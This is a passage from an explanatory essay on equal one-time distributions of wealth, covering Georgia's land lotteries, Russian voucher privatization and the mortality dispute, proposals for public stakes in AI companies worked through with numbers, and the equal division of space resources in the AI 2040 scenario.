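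Bleakley and Ferrie wanted to test the idea of a poverty trap, in which people stay poor because they can't afford to start a farm or business. A prize this large should have freed winners from such a trap. They conclude that some men probably lacked the patience, skill or caution to hold on to wealth. That may be partly right, but poor winners may also have sold at worse prices. Until 1838 buyers could not be sure when they could occupy the land, and Bleakley and Ferrie accept that early sellers may have got less than it was worth. Poor winners presumably had more reason to sell early. The figures also compare groups rather than tracing individuals, so some men who would otherwise have been poor may have become rich while others lost everything.

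An earlier Georgia lottery, in 1805, also left winners in the middle of the distribution better off. *Gender gaps in frontier entrepreneurship?* (2022) summarizes research by Poulos, which found that these winners had gained about $170 by 1820, measured by the value of the people they enslaved. Winning land did not make men more likely to run for or hold public office.

The gains from the 1832 lottery did not reach the next generation. Bleakley and Ferrie (2010), in *Shocking Behavior*, followed the families for nearly fifty years. Winners had slightly more children but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons were no wealthier in 1860 or 1870 than the sons of non-winners, and had no better jobs or literacy in 1880. Their grandchildren were no more likely to attend school or be literate. If the winners had divided their extra wealth among their children, each child would have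 been about $140 richer in 1870. The data rule out a gain that large under reasonable assumptions.

The Civil War complicates the 1870 figure, since emancipation ended all wealth in slaves. The 1860 figure avoids that problem, but many of the fathers were then only about 60 and had probably not yet left their sons anything. The findings on schooling are harder to dismiss, and they are evidence against the hope that one grant to parents will also provide for children born after it.

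An equal division could turn out better or worse than the lottery. Georgia's winners could sell to the four-fifths of entrants who had won nothing, but when everyone receives a claim, there are many more sellers for each buyer. On the other hand, winners had to farm their land, rent it out or sell it, while a share in a well-run company pays a dividend even to someone with no business skill.

### Russian inequality since 1990

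Russia offered everyone a voucher, so it has no group of losers to compare with winners, as Georgia does, and researchers have mostly had to follow inequality in the country as a whole. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2017), in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, combined surveys, tax records, national accounts and Forbes magazine's lists of billionaires. They estimate that the top tenth's share of income rose from less than 25% in 1991 to more than 45% in 1996. The bottom half's share fell from about 30% to less than 10%, then recovered to about 18% by 2015. In 2016 the average income of the bottom half was 20% lower than in 1989, though this comparison ignores the shortages and queues of the last Soviet years.

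Their wealth estimates, which are rougher, put the concentration of wealth in Russia at or above the American level. From 2005 to 2015, Russian billionaires' fortunes totaled 25–40% of a year's national income, compared with 5–15% in the United States, Germany and France.

Russian households gained little from the shares they had received. In 1990 their financial assets, mostly savings accounts, came to 70–80% of national income. Inflation then wiped out the savings, and privatization did not make up for the loss. Recorded financial assets fell as low as 20–30% of national income in the late 1990s and were little more than 70% even at the stock market's peak in 2008. By 2015 rich Russians held about as much wealth offshore as all Russian households held in recorded financial assets at home.

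Russia also let tenants take ownership of their flats for free. The value of private housing rose from less than 50% of national income in 1990 to about 200% in 2015. The division was unequal, because a family in central Moscow got a far more valuable flat than one in a remote town. But people could judge what their flat was worth to them, and no manager could strip its assets. Rising property prices explain part of the difference in results between the two giveaways.

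None of these figures isolates the effect of the vouchers. The series on wealth inequality starts in 1995, after the vouchers had expired, so it has no figures from before they were issued. For the top of the distribution it relies on about 100 billionaires, and Novokmet and colleagues had to fill in the rest using patterns from other countries. Prices also rose almost 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996, which would have impoverished pensioners and low-paid workers however the government had privatized its companies. The loans-for-shares deals, an oil boom and a flat income tax of 13% followed the vouchers. Billionaires' wealth was still very small in the 1990s and grew enormously only in the early 2000s.

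Novokmet and colleagues nonetheless think fast voucher privatization is a plausible reason why inequality rose more in Russia than in Eastern Europe. But the Czech Republic also used vouchers, and in the Eastern European countries they studied, including the Czech Republic, the top 1% ended up with 10–14% of income, compared with 20–25% in Russia. Vouchers alone therefore can't account for the Russian figure. Foreigners own much of Eastern Europe's industry, though, and their profits don't count as local incomes, so measured inequality there is lower than it would be if local people owned the same companies.

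### The dispute over death rates

The most serious accusation against mass privatization is that it killed people. In Russia the rate of premature death among men rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. Researchers agree that the rise was real but disagree about how much of it, if any, privatization caused.

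Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They defined mass privatization as transferring at least a quarter of large state companies within two years through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After they adjusted for other reforms and changes in income, mass privatization was associated with a 12.8% rise in male death rates, which Medical Xpress (2009) reported as the equivalent of about a million lives. They suggested unemployment as the main cause, since male unemployment rose by 56% with mass privatization. Many workers who lost their jobs also lost the health care their employers had provided.

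John Earle, an economist, and Scott Gehlbach, a political scientist, tried to replicate the result in a letter to the same medical journal, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). They looked only at the former Soviet Union, because the original study had found no such link in Central and Eastern Europe. They made three changes:

- They recoded the variable for mass privatization, which did not match its published definition.
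- They allowed one or two years for privatization to affect deaths.
- They allowed each country to have its own long-term trend in death rates.

Any one of these changes substantially weakened the link, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and separate trends, privatization even appeared to reduce deaths. Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, added data from Russia's regions and again found no evidence of harm. They also found little evidence that privatization had raised unemployment. *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?* (2010), a separate critique, reexamined the original data and also rejected the claim.

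Trends matter because a country's death rate may already have been rising before it privatized. If deaths were going up by 3% a year, they would be almost 13% higher after four years, and a researcher who simply compared death rates before and after could attribute the whole increase to privatization. Soviet death rates had fallen sharply during Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign in the mid-1980s and were rising again by the end of the decade.

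Stuckler, King and McKee (2010) angrily accused their critics of "data torture" and of failing to declare money from organizations that supported privatization. Their more substantial points appear in Good Authority's *Did Post-communist Privatizaton = Mass Murder?* (2010), a summary by a friend of Gehlbach. They argued that separate trends make no sense when death rates are swinging more wildly than ever in peacetime. They also saw no need for a delay, because workers were already under stress when they expected their company to be privatized.

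Their first point has some merit. If researchers estimate a country's trend partly from the crisis years, the trend can absorb some of the effect they are trying to measure. The second is weaker because, although stress may come early, job losses and the closing of a company clinic come later. The accusation about funding is irrelevant to whether the recoding was correct. A result that disappears after two reasonable changes is too fragile to support a figure of a million deaths, although this does not prove that privatization was harmless.

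Comparing towns within one country avoids many of these problems. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) covers 20 Russian towns that each depended on one company. In ten, the main company had transferred at least 90% of its shares within two years. In the other ten, it had transferred less than half in any two years. The researchers, who included Stuckler, King and McKee, paired the towns by size, income, earlier death rates and five other characteristics. Interviewers then asked almost 14,000 residents what had happened to their parents, siblings and partners.

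Between 1992 and 1998, 10.6% of the men in the fast towns died, compared with 9.3% in the slow ones. After adjusting for age, education, drinking, smoking and other differences, Azarova and colleagues estimated that men's mortality was 13% higher in the fast towns, with a margin of error from 1% to 26%.

This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, but it is far from conclusive. The range barely excludes zero. Relatives were recalling events from about twenty years earlier, and a local disaster in one or two of the 20 towns could account for much of the gap. Some companies may have privatized quickly because they were already in trouble. The results also fit poorly with unemployment as the cause, because men without work in the 1990s had higher death rates but made up 13% of the men in each group of towns.

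Even if the finding is right, it concerns the speed of privatization rather than the equality of the shares. Azarova and colleagues note that large Soviet employers had run housing, clinics and day care, and that local governments lacked the money to take over these services properly. A government could remove one plausible cause of harm by funding such services before it hands out any shares.

### Growth and the capacity of the state

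Critics also blame mass privatization for weak growth. In a 2012 article, Hamm, King and Stuckler compared 25 post-communist countries between 1990 and 2000 and linked mass privatization to slower growth, weaker states and less secure property rights. They argued that the sudden loss of revenue left governments less able to build the institutions that private companies needed. This is plausible, but weak government could also have led to mass privatization. A government too weak to sell companies one at a time may give them away quickly, and the country's economy would probably have grown slowly anyway.

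Studies of individual companies can compare firms within the same country. Estrin, Hanousek, Kočenda and Svejnar surveyed this research in 2009 and gave most weight to studies with credible methods. As in the Czech studies, companies with foreign owners usually improved. Domestic private owners brought smaller gains in Central Europe, while in Russia and most other former Soviet states they made no clear difference or made things worse. Because the results depended heavily on who took control and where, a single verdict on giving shares away is hard to support. This is also a reason to keep separate records for each company and type of owner.

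### What to record from the first day

Much of this uncertainty exists because nobody kept the relevant records. British Columbia's company could not name most of its shareholders, and Bleakley and Ferrie had to use children's birthplaces to guess who had entered the lottery.

A government that has to issue claims over three years could also draw lots to decide who gets theirs first, and pay interest to those who wait. Everyone would end up with an equal share, and for up to two years researchers could compare people who had received claims with similar people who had not. They could measure early effects on debt, work and health, but not effects on the next generation.

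A future scheme should record at least these figures:

- **Recipients:** everyone on the list, with date of birth, place of residence and the date they received their claim.
- **Starting position:** the wealth, debts, income and health of a random sample of households before the handover. With 2,000 households, an estimate that 40% still hold their claims would be accurate to within about two percentage points.
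- **Transfers:** the date and price of every sale, gift, inheritance and seizure, and what sellers in the sample did with the money.
- **Control:** the votes of the ten largest owners of each company, including votes they control through funds, relatives and nominees.
- **Companies:** output, jobs, taxes, dividends and deals with insiders, starting at least three years before the handover.
- **Towns:** deaths, employment and access to health care, also starting before the handover.
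- **Afterborn:** how many there are each year, and how many have received a claim by inheritance or gift.

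## Dividing a stake in AI companies: the proposals worked through with numbers

Several American proposals would give the public a stake in AI companies or in the wealth they create. Most of the main ones would set up a common fund, as Alaska did with its oil money. None would hand shares to everyone on a fixed list, so none is a one-time equal-share distribution. By early December 2026, none had become law or paid anyone.

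| Proposal | Pool | Who receives | Who controls the pool | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided, perhaps a gift of 1–5% of OpenAI | Every citizen | Undecided | Common fund |
| President Trump's remarks | Stakes in leading AI companies, size unstated | The American public | Federal government | Undecided |
| Senator Sanders's bill | Half of every sizeable AI company | The American people, through payments and services | A commission of seven | Common fund |
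| Altman's American Equity Fund | 2.5% of large companies each year, in shares | Adult citizens | The fund | Common fund with yearly distributions |
| Citizen's dividend in AI 2040 | No company shares | Citizens | Government | Regular cash payment |

### From an idea paper to a Senate bill

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposes a fund that could invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". It leaves open where the first money would come from, as Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Tech Policy Press dismissed the paper as a "policymercial", or marketing presented as policy.

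One possible source is a gift from OpenAI. The company has offered to donate 1–5% of its shares and has discussed this with White House officials for over a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, July 2026) also gave the figure of 5%. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would come to about $147 for each of 340 million US residents. Paying out 5% of the stake each year would give each of them about $7. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "sitting it out", although Anthropic had earlier suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

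President Trump told reporters on 5 June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Later that month he said "it would make 'em rich" (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*), but he had committed only to "look into" the idea (Beecher Local 2026, *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies*). In February 2025 he had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund. No formal fund followed, and an executive order can't create one, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute explains in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

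Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed plan on 18 June. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes it as a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee that day. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

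Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a slower approach in 2021. His American Equity Fund would tax companies above a certain size 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If such a fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27. The tax would also apply to new companies once they grew large enough, so nobody would have to predict now which ones will be important.

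In the *AI 2040* scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, the citizen's dividend would give people regular cash but no stake in any AI company.

### How Sanders's transfer would work

Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

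The bill applies to any company that takes in over $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, large AI models or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses must separate them from its AI business within 90 days. The bill's broad coverage is an advantage if Growiec and colleagues are right that the lasting income from AI will go to the owners of chips and robots, because a gift of OpenAI shares would then miss most of that income.

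The tax is also less of a one-time event than the press release suggests. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund, and wants to raise $10 billion. It must issue $10 billion of shares to the new investors and the same amount to the fund. The company is now worth $110 billion. The fund's stake rises from $50 billion to $55 billion, and the earlier private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. Raising money would therefore cost those owners half of whatever the company raised, a heavy burden in an industry that needs so much capital.

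A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders and could remove them only for cause. The commission would cast the fund's votes and choose as many directors as the fund's shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision, but to pass one it would need at least one other shareholder to vote with it or be absent.

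Sanders's office says a 5% payout could initially give everyone over $1,000. But the bill only authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less its running costs, and Congress could spend the money on health care or housing instead of direct payments. Like Alaskans since 2017, residents would wait each year to find out what legislators had decided.

The fund might also lack the cash to make these payments. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. To cover that amount from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, since private owners would receive half. If dividends came to 0.5% of the companies' value, the fund would collect $35 billion a year, or about $100 per resident. The commission could press companies to pay more, but they would then have less to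 invest.

### How much control people would get

Trammell and Ho rank such proposals by how much control they give people over capital. Philanthropy gives the least, because it depends on the rich continuing to donate. A basic income comes next, since recipients can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state act as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital gives those shareholder rights directly to citizens.

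At the extreme, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen particular machines with a kill switch. If robots did all the work, people could then shut down some capital, much as striking workers withhold their labour. They concede that the idea might sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous in critical infrastructure, but it shows that control could go much further than a shareholder vote.

On this scale, the citizen's dividend belongs with basic income. Sanders's and OpenAI's proposals are sovereign wealth funds, and OpenAI's would start with a philanthropic donation. Only dividing shares among individuals would count as universal basic capital.

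Since people can buy shares with cash, it isn't obvious why the government should choose shares for them. Besides a large fund's economies of scale, Trammell and Ho offer two reasons. People used to living on wages may save too little, and concentrated ownership can harm everyone else by giving a few people too much political power.

These reasons support different designs. Someone who wouldn't use cash to buy shares is quite likely to sell shares they are given, so the worry about saving supports inalienable shares much more than saleable ones. Economies of scale favour a common fund. The worry about concentrated power could support either, though a fund gives whoever runs it a great deal of power.

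### One pool, four designs

Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion comes to about $20,600 for each of 340 million residents, or $1,030 a year at 5%. Shared among everyone in the world, it would be about $850 each, or $43 a year.

The calculations below use that pool but are not forecasts. They rest on these illustrative assumptions:

- The shares pay out 5% of their value every year, which AI companies may not manage.
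- The population stays at 340 million, with 3.6 million births and as many deaths a year and no migration. After 25 years, 250 million original recipients are still alive and 90 million people are afterborn, since the sums ignore early deaths among them.
- Where people may sell, 60% sell as soon as they can, at 40% of the value, and spend the money. The others never sell.

In the first version, the shares keep up with inflation but do not otherwise grow.

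**Saleable shares** bring each seller about $8,200, equal to eight years' payments. Together, the 204 million sellers receive $1.68 trillion for shares worth $4.2 trillion. After 25 years, 100 million original recipients still hold a share, and some other people have inherited one.

The companies' existing owners might well be among the buyers. If they bought every share on offer, their stake would rise from 50% to 80%. They would have lost $7 trillion of shares to the tax and bought back $4.2 trillion of them for less than half that amount.

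With **inalienable shares**, all 250 million surviving recipients keep their claims. The 90 million people born after the distribution get shares only by inheritance, unless the law provides otherwise. If each share passed at death to a newborn instead of an heir, everyone would have exactly one, because this example has as many births as deaths. People would then receive the same amount as from a common fund, but each would have a vote, and legislators could not simply spend the dividends on something else.

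**A common fund with equal dividends** pays all 340 million residents $1,030 a year, including people born after the fund is set up. Residents can't sell their shares, but legislators can withhold some of the money. If Congress paid out only a quarter of it as dividends, as Alaska's legislators did in 2024, each resident would get about $257.

The pool could be distributed in **tranches**, with a fifth going to everyone alive at the start and another fifth to everyone alive every five years through year 20. The undistributed part would pay equal dividends. A child born in year 1 would receive four-fifths of a full share, a child born in year 19 one-fifth, and a child born in year 21 nothing. If the same people sold their shares each time, they would still receive $8,200 in total, but over twenty years.

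The second version assumes that the shares double in value every five years. After 25 years, a full share is worth 32 times as much, or about $659,000, and pays $32,900 a year. This version only works if buyers did not foresee the growth, because otherwise the shares would have cost far more than $20,600 at the start.

| Design | Total from selling, no growth | Total from selling, fast growth | What someone willing to sell gets in year 25, fast growth | People with a claim in year 25, leaving out inheritance |
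|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saleable shares | $8,200 | $8,200 | $0 | 100 million |
| Inalienable shares | Cannot sell | Cannot sell | $32,900 | 250 million |
| Common fund | Cannot sell | Cannot sell | $32,900 | 340 million |
| Five tranches, saleable | $8,200 | $51,000 | $0 | 129 million |

With no growth, the rule on selling makes only a moderate difference. A seller gives up $1,030 a year, but if she uses the $8,200 from the sale to clear a debt at 20% interest, she saves about $1,600 a year in interest.

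If growth is fast, she has sold her share for an eightieth of what it is later worth. Of two neighbours who started with the same share, one could be receiving $32,900 a year 25 years later and the other nothing. Distributing the share in tranches limits her loss, because she can't sell the later, more valuable portions at the first price. The government could also make the second tranche inalienable if 60% of people sold the first.

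Fast growth also makes a common fund look better, even one that politicians raid. If Congress passed on only a quarter of the payout, each resident would still get about $8,200 in year 25, as much as the seller received once. But a fund that pays out $11 trillion a year would tempt politicians far more than Alaska's does.

If the stake were shared worldwide and the population stayed the same, the same growth would turn each $850 claim into about $27,000, which would pay nearly $1,400 a year. That would be a modest supplement in the United States but a large income in the poorest countries.

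Nobody will know on the cutoff date which version is closer to the truth. A government can lift a ban on sales later, but it can't easily undo 204 million sales. This is a good reason to start with restrictions and loosen them if growth disappoints, as long as shareholders rather than officials decide when.

### How AI companies differ from mines and state factories

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, compares applying a sovereign wealth fund to AI companies to fitting "a square peg into a round hole". The comparison with earlier distributions does fail in several places, though some of the differences would help.

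Alaska's fund began with cash from oil royalties, which companies pay on what they pump even in years when they lose money. The state invests the money elsewhere. An AI company that makes a loss usually pays its shareholders nothing. A share of profits, which is how Sanders described the companies' own offers, according to Beecher Local, would usually pay nothing either. Anyone who lost their wages before the companies became profitable would own a stake that was valuable on paper but have little to live on.

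Some of the companies have not yet listed their shares, though Cameron described public offerings by OpenAI and Anthropic as drawing closer in October. Until a company lists, the Treasury would have to value its shares from a recent sale or an appraisal, and a citizen offered $8,200 for a bundle would have no market price to compare with the offer. It would make sense to delay any sales until most of the pool had traded publicly for a while. The United States already has stock markets where the shares could trade, whereas Russia and Czechoslovakia had to build theirs while they were privatizing companies.

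**The pool's contents would depend on how companies separated their AI businesses.** Suppose a technology group separates an AI business that earns $20 billion a year, but first signs a contract requiring the business to pay its former parent an extra $8 billion a year for data and the use of a brand. The AI company's profit falls to $12 billion, and the fund's half falls from $10 billion to $6 billion. The old owners lose $4 billion on their half of the AI company but gain $8 billion through the parent, which they still own outright.

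The U.S. Senate bill bans shared directors, joint ventures and loans between the two businesses, but its separation rules do not cover the prices they charge each other. Ninety days is also very little time for regulators to examine such contracts. Russian insiders similarly secured much of the value before the public could bid, so this part of the bill probably needs the most work.

Today's leading AI companies may not stay ahead, since they can lose their best staff to rivals or their customers to cheaper models. In AI 2040, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. If the industry grew 32-fold but newcomers took three-quarters of its value, a share in the original companies would grow only eightfold, to about $165,000. Sanders's fund would take half of each new company that grew large enough. A one-time distribution would leave newcomers out, although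 later tranches could include them.

**Recipients may have no wages to fall back on.** Most Russians who sold a voucher still had a job or a pension. A lack of wages strengthens the case for making claims inalienable, but it also makes that rule harder on people with urgent bills, who can't borrow against future wages either.

Good AI advice could prevent some bad sales. In 1992 few Russians could judge what a voucher was worth, but many Americans today could ask a chatbot to read the companies' accounts and compare offers. If half of the sellers in the example kept their shares as a result, 102 million people would sell instead of 204 million. Better-informed sellers should also get more than 40% of their shares' value.

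Advice would be less help to people who sell because they need money or distrust the government, and buyers could use AI to find those most desperate for cash. An adviser that belongs to one of the companies in the pool would also have a conflict of interest, because the company's owners could profit from buying back shares cheaply. People would need advice from someone with no financial interest in whether they sell.

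### Objections to a public stake

Taking half of a company's shares without payment looks like expropriation. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, which may be why Sanders's bill calls the transfer an excise tax. Courts might not accept that label. DeHaven also objects that the funds in Alaska and Norway hold money from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas AI companies belong to their investors.

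Sanders replies that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", including the books, songs and computer code of millions of people who were never paid. This is a fair reason to share some of the gains, but it doesn't explain why the public should get half, or why only Americans should benefit when people everywhere wrote the material. Taken literally, the argument supports the worldwide division, which gives each person about $850. OpenAI's paper also said that solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder, but its proposal refers to citizens and focuses mostly on the United States.

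The effect on new investment is a stronger objection. Suppose a new AI company would cost $700 million to build and has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10 billion. Investors can expect $1 billion on average, so the company is worth funding. If the government takes half of any success, they can expect only $500 million and will put their money elsewhere. A tax that applied only to companies existing today would avoid this if investors believed it would never be repeated, but the fund would then have no stake in leading companies founded later. Altman's 2.5% a year would deter investors less in the early years, though a company that lasted for decades would eventually give up as much.

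Critics quoted by The Center Square warn that companies would move abroad. Under the bill, a relocated company would still count as American if its old shareholders still own most of it, or if it keeps its management and significant business in the United States. The bill makes exceptions for companies with substantial business in the new country. The rule might discourage existing companies from moving, but it can't stop founders from starting new ones abroad.

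A voluntary gift avoids the charge of expropriation. But Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable. The price would be low, since a company's shareholders would gain from giving away 5% of it if the government's goodwill raised the value of the other 95% by more than about 5.3%.

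The state would then be regulating companies it partly owns. DeHaven points out that the federal government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and argues that it can't stay neutral if it also owns part of them. Suppose a safety rule would reduce one company's value by $100 billion. The fund, holding half the shares, would lose $50 billion, or about $147 for each resident. It would gain from a rule that kept out the company's rivals.

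Sanders wants public ownership so that the public can slow AI down. His bill lets the fund's directors put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit, forbids the commission to coordinate competing companies, and requires it to publish its votes. These are sensible protections against officials who care only about the share price, but weaker ones against voters who do. People might accept a smaller payment for the sake of safety if they received $1,030 a year, but if they lived on $32,900 a year, they might punish any politician who put it at risk.

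Dividing the shares among individuals would not remove this conflict. If a new rule halved the value of the pool, every holder of a $20,600 share would lose $10,300 and know the government was responsible. A divided stake would at least keep the government's own budget from depending on the companies.

*Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) adds that a government with a large stake has a reason never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for rescues, but Congress could still pay for one from the ordinary budget. Congress might find a rescue hard to refuse with 340 million people expecting a payment.

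The last objection is that the stake **concentrates everyone's money in one industry**. Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the public would still lose income. If AI shares fell by 80%, a $1,030 payment would shrink to about $206. A fund of the same size with a fifth of its money in AI companies would fall by 16% if its other investments held steady.

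However, concentration has the advantage of partly insuring people against losing their jobs to AI. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, AI companies will probably be very profitable, so the stake would pay most when people most needed the money. If the companies do badly, it may well be because people still have their jobs. The stake would not protect people if AI took many jobs while competition kept profits low, which could happen, because the gains would then go to customers through lower prices.

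OpenAI's more diversified design gives up some of this protection for a steadier income. A fund could start with AI shares and gradually replace some of them with other shares, but the commission would then have to sell AI shares, and its purpose under Sanders's bill is to vote them.

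## Dividing resources in space per person at a fixed date

Nobody owns the asteroids or other stars, so governments could divide them equally without taking them from anyone. Giving the public a stake in AI companies would take part of the current owners' wealth. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, includes a plan for an equal division of space resources.

### Why the first allocation might be permanent

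According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, the cost of launching a kilogram has fallen from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and SpaceX is aiming for about $10. Cheap rockets alone would not make an asteroid worth much, because keeping people alive in space is expensive. Robots that needed no people could mine the asteroid, build more robots from the metal and move on to the next one.

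The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If that output were divided equally among 8 billion people, each person would get more than 2,000 times what all of humanity uses now. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Earth's whole economy could not compete with whoever owned a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting a star. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill similarly warns that a country or company could use a temporary lead in technology to grab unowned resources in the solar system, and so make its lead last.

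The United States is the country most likely to have such a lead. *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode, discusses why SpaceX could give it around 99% of the world's launch capacity once the Starship rocket is flying. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but who owns what they dig up there is open to dispute. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026) reports that President Trump asserted America's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law on the night of the November 2026 midterm elections.

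Outside the solar system, distance would make an early allocation even harder to reverse. If someone seized an occupied galaxy, the neighbours might not find out for millions of years, according to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). They would then have to decide who was responsible for sending help.

The method of allocation would matter a great deal. *If the stars were given out today* works out what people would get if the stars followed present wealth. It uses the bank UBS's wealth figures for 2022 and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, with 100 billion stars in each. With about 8 billion people, the averages per person are:

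| Wealth today | Part of the population | Galaxies if they follow wealth | Galaxies if everyone gets the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 6 | 2.5 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 79 | 2.5 |

The poorest two-fifths of humanity would get about 80 times as much from an equal division. But even 0.03 of a galaxy is some 3 billion stars, so it is debatable how much the difference matters.

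### What the AI 2040 plan proposes

In the scenario, the world delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The superintelligences then help governments plan the settlement of space. The AI Futures Project put the details in an epilogue and in a supplement called the Space Governance Plan, which it lists under "Speculative Analysis". Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains on Astral Codex Ten that the team feared discussing which type of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

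A commenter on the launch post for *AI 2040* describes the basic grant as a ticket for everyone, worth on average a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies. That implies around 10 billion recipients, slightly more than the number of people likely to be alive in 2040. Holders may sell their tickets, and *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the LessWrong essay that criticizes the plan, reports that in the epilogue some people buy up other people's galaxies. The essay also describes these terms:

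- 10% of the resources go to people who behaved altruistically.
- The supplement floats a waiting period before anyone may sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic.
- The supplement also floats distributing 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

A set of universal rights would include bans on slavery and torture. The supplement leaves the exact limits of those bans for superintelligent AI to work out. One of the scenario's authors, replying to a comment about this, wrote that handing such problems to the AIs is "basically the right move" and that the epilogue sketches what the answers might look like, so the terms are closer to an illustration than to a draft treaty.

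The supplement's main reason for settling the division in advance is that people who expect bargaining power to decide who gets what will spend the years before 2040 competing for position when they should be cooperating to make AI safe. Promising everyone an equal claim gives them less to fight over, provided they believe the promise.

### The comparison with Russian vouchers

The LessWrong critic ranks the future in *AI 2040* among the best 5% of likely outcomes, but objects to its permanent underclass. The epilogue treats this underclass as tolerable because even its members would be rich by today's standards. Because people could trade their claims to space for assets on Earth, whoever was wealthy when AGI arrived could buy most of space and keep it forever. The critic likens this to Russia's vouchers, which also went to everyone and could be sold.

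The critic argues that this matters because it could affect how long people live. A mind running on a computer needs energy, so a person with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as a person with one. An extra year of life might be worth as much as the one before, whereas a second mansion adds little to a rich person's life. The critic therefore describes people with one galaxy as "permanently sentenced to die roughly 1000x sooner".

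The critic also points out that poor people in rich countries no longer die of famine or plague but still die of poverty, through rationed medicine or homelessness. This part of the argument is weaker. They die for lack of something that costs a small fraction of their country's wealth, and apart from more time, it is hard to see what the owner of 100 billion stars would lack.

A more immediate argument concerns incentives. If people believe they will keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they have a reason to take reckless bets now and to fight any safety rule that might delay their gains. The supplement had raised the same danger, but the critic argues that saleable claims bring it back, because money made before AGI can buy galaxies afterward. Setting aside 10% for altruists would not help much, because frightened people tend to hoard and some would fake altruism to get a share. The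 critic also expects politicians to drop the condition from "a permanent underclass is fine if everyone is rich."

Shares in space would resemble Russia's vouchers in some ways. Nobody can say what a galaxy is worth, just as Russians could not judge the value of a factory. Rich buyers would be present from the first day, and anyone who sold their share would not get another.

But early sales explain less of what happened in Russia than the critic assumes. Even Russians who kept a stake ended up with little, mainly because insiders had already taken most of the shares and could divert the profits on the rest. Banning sales would have left citizens with the same weak claims.

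In space, the insiders would be whoever builds the rockets and probes. A schoolteacher with a claim to two galaxies could not get there alone. If one company launched every probe, it could charge the teacher most of what the galaxies are worth, and the teacher would keep little of the value of an equal share. The critic's proposals do not address this problem, which may be the closest parallel with Russia.

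Russians got their vouchers during an economic collapse, while people in *AI 2040* would already be receiving a generous citizen's dividend, so few would have to sell a galaxy to cover their living expenses.

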